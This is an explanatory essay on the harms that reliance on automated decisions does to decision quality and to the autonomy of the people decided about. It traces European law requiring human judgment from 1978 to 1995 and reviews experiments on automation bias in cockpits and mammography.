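# Harms to decision quality and to autonomy from reliance on automated decisions

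## What the two harms are

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which a computer system determines the outcome, even if an official signs it afterwards. Welfare agencies, banks, employers and schools use them to decide who gets a benefit, a loan, an interview or a grade. The decision-maker is the official or organisation responsible for the result, and the decision-subject is the person it concerns. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes systems that run on hand-written rules in automated decision-making (EDPS, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025)).

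Critics say that automated decisions cause two harms. The first is to decision quality, because officials who rely on a machine's output stop checking it and decide worse. The second is to autonomy and dignity, because an institution that applies fixed rules to someone's recorded data leaves that person no way to affect the result. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, trace both complaints to papers that the European Commission wrote in the early 1990s while drafting a data protection law. Lawmakers have since responded to both by requiring a human to intervene. But Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the motives for such a right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on every one.

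### From data to outcome

For example, Amsterdam's city government built Smart Check to screen welfare applications, piloted it in 2023 and then dropped it. The system used data the city already held. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists home address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. The software turned these into 15 features per applicant, which formed the applicant's profile, the set of recorded or inferred traits from which a system evaluates a person. A statistical model converted the profile into a risk score, which was compared with a threshold. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and documentation, puts that threshold at 0.56. Applications above it went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant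 in or visit her home.

The legal scholar Lee Bygrave splits this sequence into generating a profile (inferring traits from patterns in data) and applying it (treating the person accordingly). Bygrave (2000), *Minding the machine*, points out that the European rule of the time directly restricted only the second step. Either step can fail on its own. An office can infer something false about a claimant, or it can infer something true that doesn't justify how it then treats them.

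The source of the rule also matters. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes three ways to produce one. Programmers may translate a written policy into code, as when software compares an income with a legal ceiling. A model may learn to imitate past human judgments, as essay-grading software does. Or a model may learn from old records to predict a chosen target, such as repayment of a loan. Translated policies are prone to bugs and to programmers' guesses about vague wording. Models that imitate human judgments reproduce the habits of the people who made them, and predictions are only as good as the target. Smart Check learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels for those cases were open to subjective interpretation, so its training data partly reflected the opinions of earlier caseworkers.

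### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

Suppose that a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 800 from people who qualify and 200 from people who don't. As a simplification, assume that someone later establishes the truth about every claim. The office uses a program that scores each claim for the risk that the claimant does not qualify, and refuses claims that score above a threshold. The program decides 900 claims correctly, paying 740 people who qualify and refusing 160 who don't.

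That leaves 100 mistakes. Sixty people who qualify are refused. These refusals are false positives, because a "positive" here is a finding that something is wrong with the claim. Forty people who don't qualify get the money, and these approvals are false negatives.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the office raises it, the program refuses fewer people, so some of the 60 get their benefit, but so do more people who don't qualify. Lowering it leads to more refusals of people with good claims. Lighthouse Reports suspects that Amsterdam set its threshold too low for the pilot. More than half of the cases in the model's training data carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of the real population. On this account, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which found problems at nearly the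 same rate as before. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that false positives fell and the model appeared to beat the old method. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an outsider can't easily tell which is right because Lighthouse Reports had only aggregate results that the city computed for it.

### Where the human stands

Under full automation, the program's output takes effect without anyone looking at it. The imaginary office sends out 60 wrong refusals and 40 wrong payments, and these mistakes are corrected only if somebody complains.

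In decision support, a program supplies a score, ranking or recommendation, and an officer is meant to decide. Amsterdam described Smart Check this way. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register therefore states that there was no automated decision-making, and it mentions work instructions and training against excessive trust in the model.

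With review on request, the output takes effect at once and a human looks at it again if the decision-subject asks. Lazcoz and de Hert illustrate the difference with two examples from a 2020 Commission policy paper. Only a human may reject an application for social security, while a program may reject a credit card application as long as a human can review the decision afterwards. They cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observed that people wrongly granted a benefit have no reason to challenge the decision, unlike people wrongly refused one. In the imaginary office, review on request therefore reaches at most 60 of the 100 mistakes, and only if every wrongly refused claimant has the time and confidence to object. Binns thought those resources were very unevenly spread.

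The line between decision support and full automation is less clear than formal roles suggest. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Bygrave similarly argued in 2000 that a decision formally made by a person still counts as solely automated if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes official. For a claimant, a signature on the decision letter is therefore weak evidence that a person assessed the result.

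### Worse decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output when the available evidence would have shown the error.

The second half of that definition affects which mistakes count as over-reliance. Suppose an officer reviews all 1,000 claims, and the file contains evidence of the error in 70 of the program's 100 mistakes, such as a payslip that contradicts the income database. In the other 30, the file contains no such evidence. A perfect reviewer could raise the number of correct decisions from 900 to 970. An officer who accepts every decision the program makes leaves the number at 900, and she has over-relied 70 times, not 100.

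Whether the program has made decisions worse depends on the comparison. If the same officers used to get 930 claims right on their own, and stopped reading the files once the program arrived, the office has lost 30 correct decisions. If they used to get 850 right, blind deference has gained the office 50, though it still falls 70 short of what careful review could achieve. "Reliance makes people decide worse" can mean worse than they did before the program or worse than they could do with careful review, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The 850 case is plausible. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is severely critical of these systems, but it cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants did.

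Disagreeing with the machine more often does not necessarily improve officers' decisions. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's output, and it can either correct a mistake or introduce one. If an officer corrects 50 of the program's mistakes but overturns 60 of its correct results, the office ends up with 890 correct results, 10 fewer than the program would have reached alone.

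The quality of decisions also depends on who bears the mistakes, not only on how many decisions are correct. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the first version of Amsterdam's model flagged 43.88 percent of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86 percent of those with it. Yet among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch nationals (39.60 percent against 33.33 percent). Which group it treated less fairly depends on which of these error rates one thinks a fair system should equalise.

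The grounds for a decision also matter. Lazcoz and de Hert note that an accurate output can still be unfair or unlawful. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely on quantifiable information and exclude the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a benefits office that can count missed appointments but has nowhere to record why someone missed them has started to judge attendance instead of need.

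### Lost influence

The complaint about influence is based on the fact that software takes in only the information its designers gave it a place for. The textbook chapter on legitimacy describes a case from an American state that used an automated assessment to decide who got a publicly funded caregiver. The assessment had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone who saw the person would have understood at once, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

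Lazcoz and de Hert call the threat to the decision-subject here machine determinism. The outcome follows from the profile by fixed processing, so nothing the person says or does at that point can change it. A claimant might still get a different result next year by moving house or spending her savings. The textbook chapter calls this recourse. It varies a great deal with a person's means, and it is different from the claimant being able to answer the case against her today.

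Machine determinism harms a claimant by denying her influence over the decision, and making the program less predictable would not fix this. Let *p* be her profile, *s* whatever she has to say, and *d* the decision. Under machine determinism, *d* = *f*(*p*), so changing *s* never changes *d*. If the programmers add a random number *r*, so that *d* = *f*(*p*, *r*), the profile no longer determines the outcome, but she still has no influence over it. She also has a new grievance, since people generally regard benefits awarded at random as arbitrary. She lacks a procedure of the form *d* = *g*(*p*, *s*), in which a relevant fact or argument from her could change the decision. The function *g* can be deterministic. For example, a program that recalculates a benefit whenever a claimant corrects her income gives her some influence without any randomness.

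A claimant can have influence in this sense and still lose. For example, she had influence if the officer would have reversed the refusal on seeing proof of low savings, even if her bank statement shows high savings and the refusal stands.

Fixed rules also protect people, because officials with discretion can be biased, moody or inconsistent. The textbook chapter counts inconsistency as a threat to autonomy, since people can't plan their lives around decisions that change with the caseworker. Rigid rules long predate computers, and a clerk who applies a rule book to the letter can leave a claimant as helpless as a program does. Green describes a permanent tension in welfare offices, courts and schools between treating everyone alike and responding to the individual case, with no objectively correct balance. Automation did not create the problem of rigid bureaucracy, but worsens it by pushing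 hard towards treating everyone alike.

### One harm without the other

The two harms often occur together, because a procedure that can't take in what the claimant knows will miss facts and so make mistakes, as with the amputee. But each can also occur alone. The table shows four claimants at the imaginary office.

| | **What she says could change the outcome** | **Nothing she says could change the outcome** |
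|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | An officer reads her letter, checks her savings and correctly refuses. *Neither harm.* | The program correctly refuses her, and no one at the office will discuss it. *Lost influence alone.* |
| **Wrong outcome** | An officer gives her a courteous hearing, then trusts the score over her payslip and wrongly refuses. *A worse decision alone.* | The program refuses her on an outdated income record, and the office has no channel for correcting it. *Both harms.* |

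The courteous hearing belongs in the left-hand column only if the officer was open to changing the result and, on this occasion, gave the score too much weight. If she listens politely to everyone but always confirms the score, the claimant was never given a real hearing and the case belongs in the right-hand column, though the claimant may be unable to tell the difference.

The claimant who gets a correct refusal and no discussion is a harder case. What did she lose if nothing true she could have said would have changed the result? One answer is that neither she nor the office knew this beforehand, and that she had an interest in putting her case whatever the outcome. Bygrave goes further and suggests that the "simple fact of being judged by a machine" may insult a person's dignity, at least where she had no reason to expect it. He adds that the legal weight of her sense of insult depends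 on whether many others would find it reasonable. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, and a reader who is not persuaded by Bygrave's answer will see much less harm in the right-hand column.

An automated decision can be bad even when the person it affects is happy with it. Bygrave imagines a bank's automated service that offers someone a loan on terms she finds agreeable, but the offer is worse than she deserves because the program ignores certain facts about her life. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of decision quality.

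Separating the harms also makes it easier to see which one a repair reduces. If the office improves its program until it is right about 990 claims, few claims remain in the bottom row, but the people in the right-hand column have no more say than before.

### Whose autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity to run her life by her own reasons, which includes having some say in the decisions that shape it. Dignity is her standing as someone whose point of view counts and who is owed an answer by those with power over her.

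The complaint about lost influence concerns the autonomy of the decision-subject. The decision-maker also has autonomy, meaning that she is free and able to reach her own judgment on a claim. Officers can lose this autonomy even when no rule forbids overrides. The EDPS describes operators who hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to question it. The claimant then usually loses autonomy too, because nobody she can talk to is able to act on what she says. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore call human intervention by the institution a precondition for control by the person it decides about.

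An officer's autonomy and a claimant's usually go together, but either can exist without the other. An officer with complete discretion who throws away claimants' letters unread leaves them with no autonomy. And if the law requires the office to recalculate a benefit as soon as a claimant sends in a valid payslip, the claimant can change the outcome even though the officer has no choice.

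## How European law came to require human judgment, 1978–1995

### The French act of 1978

The idea that a human must be involved in certain decisions entered data protection law in France. Bygrave traces the later European rules to sections 2 and 3 of the French act of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and liberties. Under section 2, a court making a decision that appraised someone's conduct could not rely at all on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government offices and private companies could use such processing for these decisions, as long as it was not the only basis.

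French legislators set a stricter rule for courts than for offices and companies. If a program rated a man as unreliable, a judge could not use the rating as any part of her grounds, but a benefits officer could rely on it if she also had some other ground. The later European drafts adopted only the looser rule.

Section 3 gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind an automated result used against them. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, reprint the French text and note that France moved and reworded both provisions in 2004 to align them with European law. Hardly any other country had a similar rule before 1995. Bygrave found one in Portugal's first data protection law (1991) and one in Spain's (1992).

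### The data shadow, 1990

The European Commission, which drafts European legislation, took up the French rule in 1990. Its motive was partly commercial, since it wanted personal data to move freely between member states and a common level of protection would remove their grounds for blocking transfers. Its *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990), usually cited as COM(90) 314, therefore came with a draft directive, a European law that each member state has to write into its own statutes.

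Article 14(2) of the draft gave people a right not to be subject to an "administrative or private decision" that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of automatic processing of data defining their profile or personality. The wording follows the French act closely but does not mention courts.

The Commission's explanation, which Bygrave quotes, was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. If a powerful institution decides about someone solely from her "data shadow", the data that stand in for her, she loses the ability to influence what happens inside that institution. She would have the same grievance if the data were perfectly accurate, because the institution would still have no reason to ask her anything.

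The Commission also proposed a companion directive on telephone networks, which would have banned telecommunications companies from creating electronic profiles of their subscribers. This ban covered the making of profiles as well as their use. Bygrave records that the Commission later deleted it, citing subsidiarity, the principle that Europe should leave to member states what they can handle themselves. The general directive had never contained a similar ban.

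### The commentary of 1992

The European Parliament approved the general draft in March 1992 with many amendments, and the European Commission rewrote it as the *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), or COM(92) 422. The rule on automated decisions became Article 16, which the Commission explained in a commentary on pages 26 and 27.

The commentary opens with a different worry from the one of 1990. Software was becoming more sophisticated, and the Commission mentioned expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. It feared that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and end up "abdicating his own responsibilities". The Commission said this "may become a major problem in future", but cited no study or example to support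 the forecast.

It then set three conditions for the new right. One was that the decision had to be adverse, with consequences for the person, so sending a brochure to people whom a computer had picked from a list did not count.

The decision also had to come solely from automatic processing. The Commission wanted to forbid the "strict application by the user" of the system's results. A computer could assist, but "human judgment must have its place". An employer would therefore breach the principle by rejecting a job applicant solely because of her results in a computerised psychological evaluation, or by using the software to mark applicants and rank them in order of preference solely on the basis of a personality test. The second practice is close to what is now called decision support, since a manager could still choose whom to hire from the list. The Commission did not explain why it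 objected to the list, but presumably it thought that the applicants at the bottom had in effect already been rejected.

Finally, the processing had to compare the person's data with a standard profile considered good or bad. The rule did not cover a cash machine that refused a withdrawal because a customer had passed her credit limit, since the machine did not evaluate her personality. By the same reasoning, it would not cover a benefits program that only compared a claimant's income with a legal ceiling. The rule therefore excluded a large share of the automated decisions that public offices make, however serious the result for the claimant.

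The Commission added that the share of human judgment must be in proportion to the danger that a fully computerised decision would pose to the individual. Requiring more human work where more is at stake would have been useful. But the commentary attributes this rule to a new paragraph 2, and the paragraph 2 printed in the same document does not include it. That paragraph lists only two situations in which an institution may decide by machine, under a contract or under a law, with safeguards in each case. A member state that copied the article faithfully would not have enacted the proportionality rule.

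Parliament had asked for a wider exception, which would have allowed automated decisions wherever the person consented or the two sides had a contract or a similar relationship of trust. The Commission refused, arguing that when the parties are not on equal terms, neither consent nor the hope of a contract sufficiently protects the weaker one. It gave the example of a job-seeker, who will agree to a test because they need work.

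### The loan and the flesh-and-blood study

The Commission's other example is a lender that scores applicants for risk. The lender may approve a loan on the score alone, but if the score is negative, it must protect the applicant's legitimate interests, for example by deferring its final answer until staff have made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

This arrangement differs from both decision support and review on request. In the imaginary benefits office of the previous section, the program approves 780 claims and refuses 220. Under the lender's arrangement, officers would study the 220 before anyone received a refusal, without claimants having to complain. They would therefore review the claims of all 60 people whom the program wrongly refuses. They would not read the 780 approved files, which would save work but let the 40 wrong payments go out unexamined.

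This works well for the applicant, provided that the officer really studies the file. But she starts out knowing that the machine has already marked it as bad. If the Commission was right that people give such results too much weight, she may do so too.

### Article 15

Negotiation took another three years. CIPIL, a law centre at Cambridge that has collected the drafting papers, lists dozens of meetings of a Council working party, along with notes from national governments and comments from the Banking Federation. The rule became Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995). The table shows how the rule's scope changed during drafting.

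| Text | Decisions covered | Part played by automatic processing | What the processing had to concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 1978, courts | Decisions that appraise human conduct | Any basis | Profile or personality |
| France 1978, government and private | Decisions that appraise human conduct | Sole basis | Profile or personality |
| Draft of 1990 | Administrative or private decisions that assess conduct | Sole basis | Profile or personality |
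| Draft of 1992 | Administrative or private decisions that adversely affect the person | Sole basis | A personality profile |
| Article 15, 1995 | Decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect the person | Sole basis | Certain personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct |

The final text was wider in one respect, because it could apply when an institution had no formal personality profile. Bygrave thought it might cover an automated decision on a retirement pension that used only income and assets, since the two figures together make a rudimentary profile. A Norwegian government committee had concluded in 1997 that it would not, so the rule's scope was unclear even for a common kind of decision.

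Two main exceptions survived from the 1992 draft. A company could make an automated decision when entering into or carrying out a contract, if it gave the person what she had asked for or took suitable measures to protect her interests. A member state could also authorise such decisions by passing a law that included safeguards. Bygrave disliked the assumption that people who get what they ask for have no complaint. If an employer hired a woman solely on the basis of a psychometric test, she would have no right to object, even if she found the test demeaning or it failed to show that she was qualified for a better job.

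The safeguard for contracts became weaker in the final negotiations. In the 1992 draft, the measures "must include" arrangements that allowed the person to defend her point of view. The version adopted in 1995 listed arrangements for putting her point of view only as an example of a suitable measure. Bygrave argued that, given the purpose of the rule, those responsible for the decision must still receive her view and take it into account before deciding. This reading is sensible, but the drafters had removed the words that would have settled the matter.

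### Why it was little used

Lazcoz and de Hert, drawing on Mendoza and Bygrave, describe Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. They wrote that, as of 2022, neither it nor its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, had been central to a case before the EU's Court of Justice.

Part of the explanation is that the right applied only if several conditions held at once, which is why Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. There had to be a decision, it had to have a legal or significant effect, and it had to be based solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate certain personal aspects. Bygrave found little official guidance on what these conditions meant. Full automation of the relevant kind also still seemed to him far from widespread in 2000.

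The form of the right weakened protection further. The 1992 commentary had described Article 16 both as a right to refuse certain decisions and as a prohibition of them, and the directive left states free to choose between the two. Belgium banned such decisions. Norway gave people a right that they had to exercise, so an institution could keep making these decisions until somebody objected. Italy banned them in courts and public administration but gave people only a qualified right to object to private ones. Where the law depended on objections, it helped only people who knew that a decision about them had been automated. Even if someone objected successfully, on Bygrave's reading, the institution had to review the criteria behind the decision critically but did not have to change them or add new ones.

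The word "solely" in Article 15 offered the easiest way to avoid the rule. Mendoza and Bygrave cite a German judgment of January 2014 about SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit scores. As they summarise it, the Federal Court of Justice held that the scoring fell outside the German version of Article 15 because it only prepared evidence for a credit decision that a person made. The court said the rule would apply only if a lender decided exclusively on a score, without any further substantive check. An applicant can hardly establish that from a refusal letter.

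Bygrave expected Article 15 to matter more in the private sector than in the public sector, because administrative law in many countries already gave people broad rights to appeal government decisions.

### The contrast with the United States

The United States had no equivalent right. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones argues in *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017) that European lawmakers gave people a right to a human to protect their dignity, whereas American policymakers favoured full automation because they regarded computers as fair and objective. The Commission was worried in 1992 by the computers' objectivity, which it described as only apparent.

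Lazcoz and de Hert recount that the American scholar Daniel Solove, writing in 2001, cited Article 15 as evidence that European regulators had recognised a problem that American privacy law neglected. He compared people recorded in institutional databases to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who faces an authority that doesn't give reasons or listen to them.

In July 2000, however, the Commission accepted the "safe harbor" agreement, which set the terms on which American companies could receive personal data from the EU. Bygrave found no trace of the Article 15 principle in it, so companies could meet the terms without offering anyone a human decision. The committee of European data protection authorities had wanted the principle included, although it ranked it as "additional" rather than basic. By 2017 the rule had spread to a few other places, including Senegal, Angola, Lesotho, South Africa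 and Macau, according to Mendoza and Bygrave.

### One fear with two consequences

The Commission gave one reason in 1990, about people losing influence, and another in 1992, about officials deferring to machines. Scholars later combined these into one fear with two consequences, but the Commission never did so itself.

In an article published in 2000 and again in another journal in 2001, Bygrave called people's loss of influence the central concern. The second concern was that decision-makers would accept results automatically, and so investigate less and decide less for themselves. He also read a threat to human dignity into both passages. In 2017 Mendoza and Bygrave kept the same order, describing the weakening of people's influence as the primary catalyst for Article 15.

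Lazcoz and de Hert, citing that chapter, summarize the account as one in which humans abdicate their responsibility to machines, which leads institutions to decide worse and exposes the people they decide about to machine determinism. They match each consequence with a purpose for human intervention, which makes it possible for the person to contest the decision and makes someone accountable for how the institution handles data. They consider accountability the more important and more neglected of the two purposes, reversing Bygrave's order.

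The account is useful, though neater than its sources. The 1992 commentary concerns responsibility and does not claim that decisions get worse, so the concern with quality is partly the scholars' addition. The addition is natural, because there would be little reason to fear trusting a machine too much if it were always right for the right reasons. The 1990 passage is harder to fit into the account. It describes institutions that decide on the basis of profiles, which they can do without anyone abdicating responsibility. For example, a legislature might debate a fixed formula for housing benefit, adopt it openly and take full responsibility for the results. A claimant would still be unable to influence her own case, so people can lose influence through deliberate policy as well as through abdication.

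### Asking a human to cure human deference

The Commission was worried about human decision-makers who trust a machine too much, but its remedy was to restrict decisions in which no human takes part. That remedy did not fit the problem, because the official in the Commission's warning does take part in the decision and goes wrong by relying too much on the machine.

The drafters were aware of this. By forbidding "strict application" of a system's results, the Commission meant to cover the official who signs whatever the program produces, and Bygrave reads "solely" the same way. This deals with total deference, at least on paper, but not with an official who does some work and still gives the score too much weight, which is how the Commission itself described the danger. The officer in the imaginary benefits office who over-relied 70 times might have read every file and believed the program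 over the payslips. None of her decisions would then be solely automated, and the office would still do no better than the program alone.

Involving a human is a more promising remedy for lost influence, since a person can listen to things for which the software has no field. But the basic rule in Article 15 did not require that person to listen. An officer could satisfy it by studying the same database record that the program had used, without hearing from the claimant, who would still be judged on her data shadow.

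Adding an official could even leave the claimant worse off. The directive required member states to let people learn the logic of automated processing "at least" where Article 15 applied, and the chance to put one's point of view was part of that article's exceptions. An institution that had an employee handle the score before the decision letter went out could take its decisions outside Article 15, and the claimant could then lose both guarantees. Any benefit to the claimant depended on how often the employee would notice that the program was wrong, and the Commission had offered no evidence about that.

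## What experiments found about over-reliance on machines, 1983–2012

Engineers and psychologists had been studying over-reliance on machines in factories and cockpits for years before the European Commission warned about it in 1992. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why it arises. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where an operator in a control room supervises an automated process. She based her argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own.

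### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, which in practice means watching the machine for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because operators have had so little practice. Physical skills fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. She then can't easily tell whether the odd readings come from the original fault or from her own correction. She also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Manual operators would get this by entering the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, but an emergency doesn't allow that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process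 by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

Monitoring a machine is no easier. Laboratory work on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on something for only about half an hour if it rarely changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company also installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer uses more factors than the operator can and works faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought an operator could check the details only if the computer used methods and a pace that a person could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

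An official who receives a risk score from a statistical model is in a similar position, because she can't redo the calculation in her head. But she has the claimant's file and rarely has to act within seconds. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. How far Bainbridge's argument applies to a benefits office therefore depends a good deal on how long an official gets for each file.

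### Watching a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed the first empirical evidence that "complacency" about automation harms performance. In their flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. Those with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

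This evidence suggests that complacency is more a way of rationing attention than a character flaw. People with several tasks look away from the one that seems to need them least. If so, an employer could fix the problem by giving reviewers no other tasks.

Working on one task at a time probably doesn't prevent over-reliance in most office work. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed later research and found over-reliance in single tasks as well. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the machine's answer was complicated. Deciding whether a claimant really lives alone is closer to diagnosis than to watching a gauge, so an official handling one file at a time in a quiet room might still rely too heavily on the score.

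### Silent machines and false alarms

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) divided the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't signal it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Officers in the imaginary benefits office can make both kinds of error when its program flags claims for refusal. An officer makes an omission error if she approves an unflagged claim without looking at a bank statement that shows large savings, and the office pays out money it shouldn't. She makes a commission error if she refuses a flagged claim despite a payslip that proves entitlement, and the claimant goes without a benefit. Training her to question flags would not help with unflagged claims.

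Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights during which the warning system displayed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

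Pilots might shut down engines too readily even without a computer, so this result alone doesn't show that the computer was the cause. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists.

### The same task with and without an aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a more controlled comparison, published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

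Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six events, and on another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, or 65 percent, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

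The miss rates of 41 and 3 percent measure attention, not accuracy. Skitka counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing, so pressing the wrong button did not count as a miss. On the 88 ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, students with the aid averaged 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for those without it.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.67 against 83.68. Aviation Today's article, which warns pilots about the "numbing effect" of computers, leaves this out, so a reader would conclude that the students were better off without the aid. The students with the aid did do worse on particular events, which would matter a great deal if one were a real engine fire.

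### Cancers that the software missed

The students were playing an unfamiliar game for course credit, whereas British film readers are experienced in their work, which is to examine breast X-rays and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on the X-ray for them to check. A clinical trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found that the marks made no significant difference to the readers' average performance.

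Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, suspected that the average concealed something, so they asked how likely the reader was to fail when the software had already failed. This treated the reader and the software as parts of one system, as a reliability engineer would. The trial contained too few software failures to answer the question, so they deliberately chose 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed.

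Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined these cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. The researchers hadn't expected such a low figure and wondered whether the cases were simply hard, so they gave the same X-rays to 19 other readers, who worked without the software and recalled 68 percent. The table shows the share of cancers that each group recalled.

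| Cancers | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest for the unmarked cancers, as expected if readers took an unmarked X-ray as a sign of health. Six senior readers later examined the cancers knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on any X-ray. Excluding those raised both groups' results, but a gap remained (61 percent against 73 percent).

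These results call for caution because the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, having planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers that it had marked correctly. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that the readers without the software were slightly better to begin with. Another possibility is that the software partly raised readers' threshold for recalling anyone. Readers with it cleared 90 percent of healthy women, compared with 86 percent for the other group, although this difference wasn't significant either.

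It is also debatable whether the readers were irrational. According to an earlier evaluation, the software caught about 90 percent of cancers but placed an average of two marks on every case. Most marks were therefore distractions, and an X-ray with no marks was evidence against cancer. Readers had learned this during the trial, but the researchers then gave them, without warning, a set of cases in which it no longer held. Some didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of marks might be sensible in some circumstances. Readers who did so would still look less carefully at the X-rays of women whose cancers the software missed.

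### Why people defer

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes explanations of automation bias based on mental shortcuts from those based on too much trust. Skitka and her colleagues had proposed causes of both kinds, and their data support some better than others.

Saving effort is the simplest explanation. Skitka and her colleagues wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort", and an aid makes this easier to do. However, the students with the aid reported working just as hard as those without it and found the task just as difficult. They were also no better at keeping the target centred, though they should have been if the aid had freed up much of their attention.

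Reduced attention explains omission errors well, since someone who waits for an alert has no reason to look when none comes. It explains commission errors less well. A person who follows a false instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Alberdi and colleagues raise the same question about the X-ray readers in their study. Some probably stopped searching an unmarked X-ray too early, but others may have seen an abnormality and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The difference matters in an office because more time per file helps an official who hasn't read the payslip, but not one who has read it and trusts the score more.

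Another suggested explanation is that people obey computers as they obey other authorities because they believe computers are smarter, but this doesn't fit the students very well. They guessed that the aid announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, and they still followed most of its false instructions. People can evidently have a low opinion of a machine and still defer to it in the moment. Aviation Today instead suggests self-doubt, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may suspect that he has fallen behind before he suspects the computer.

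Trust did matter somewhat. Students who estimated that the aid gave more false instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka concluded the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but she appears to have misread the signs of the correlations in her own table. It is also unclear whether distrust led to fewer errors or the reverse, because students who watched the gauges would catch more of the aid's failures and so give higher estimates.

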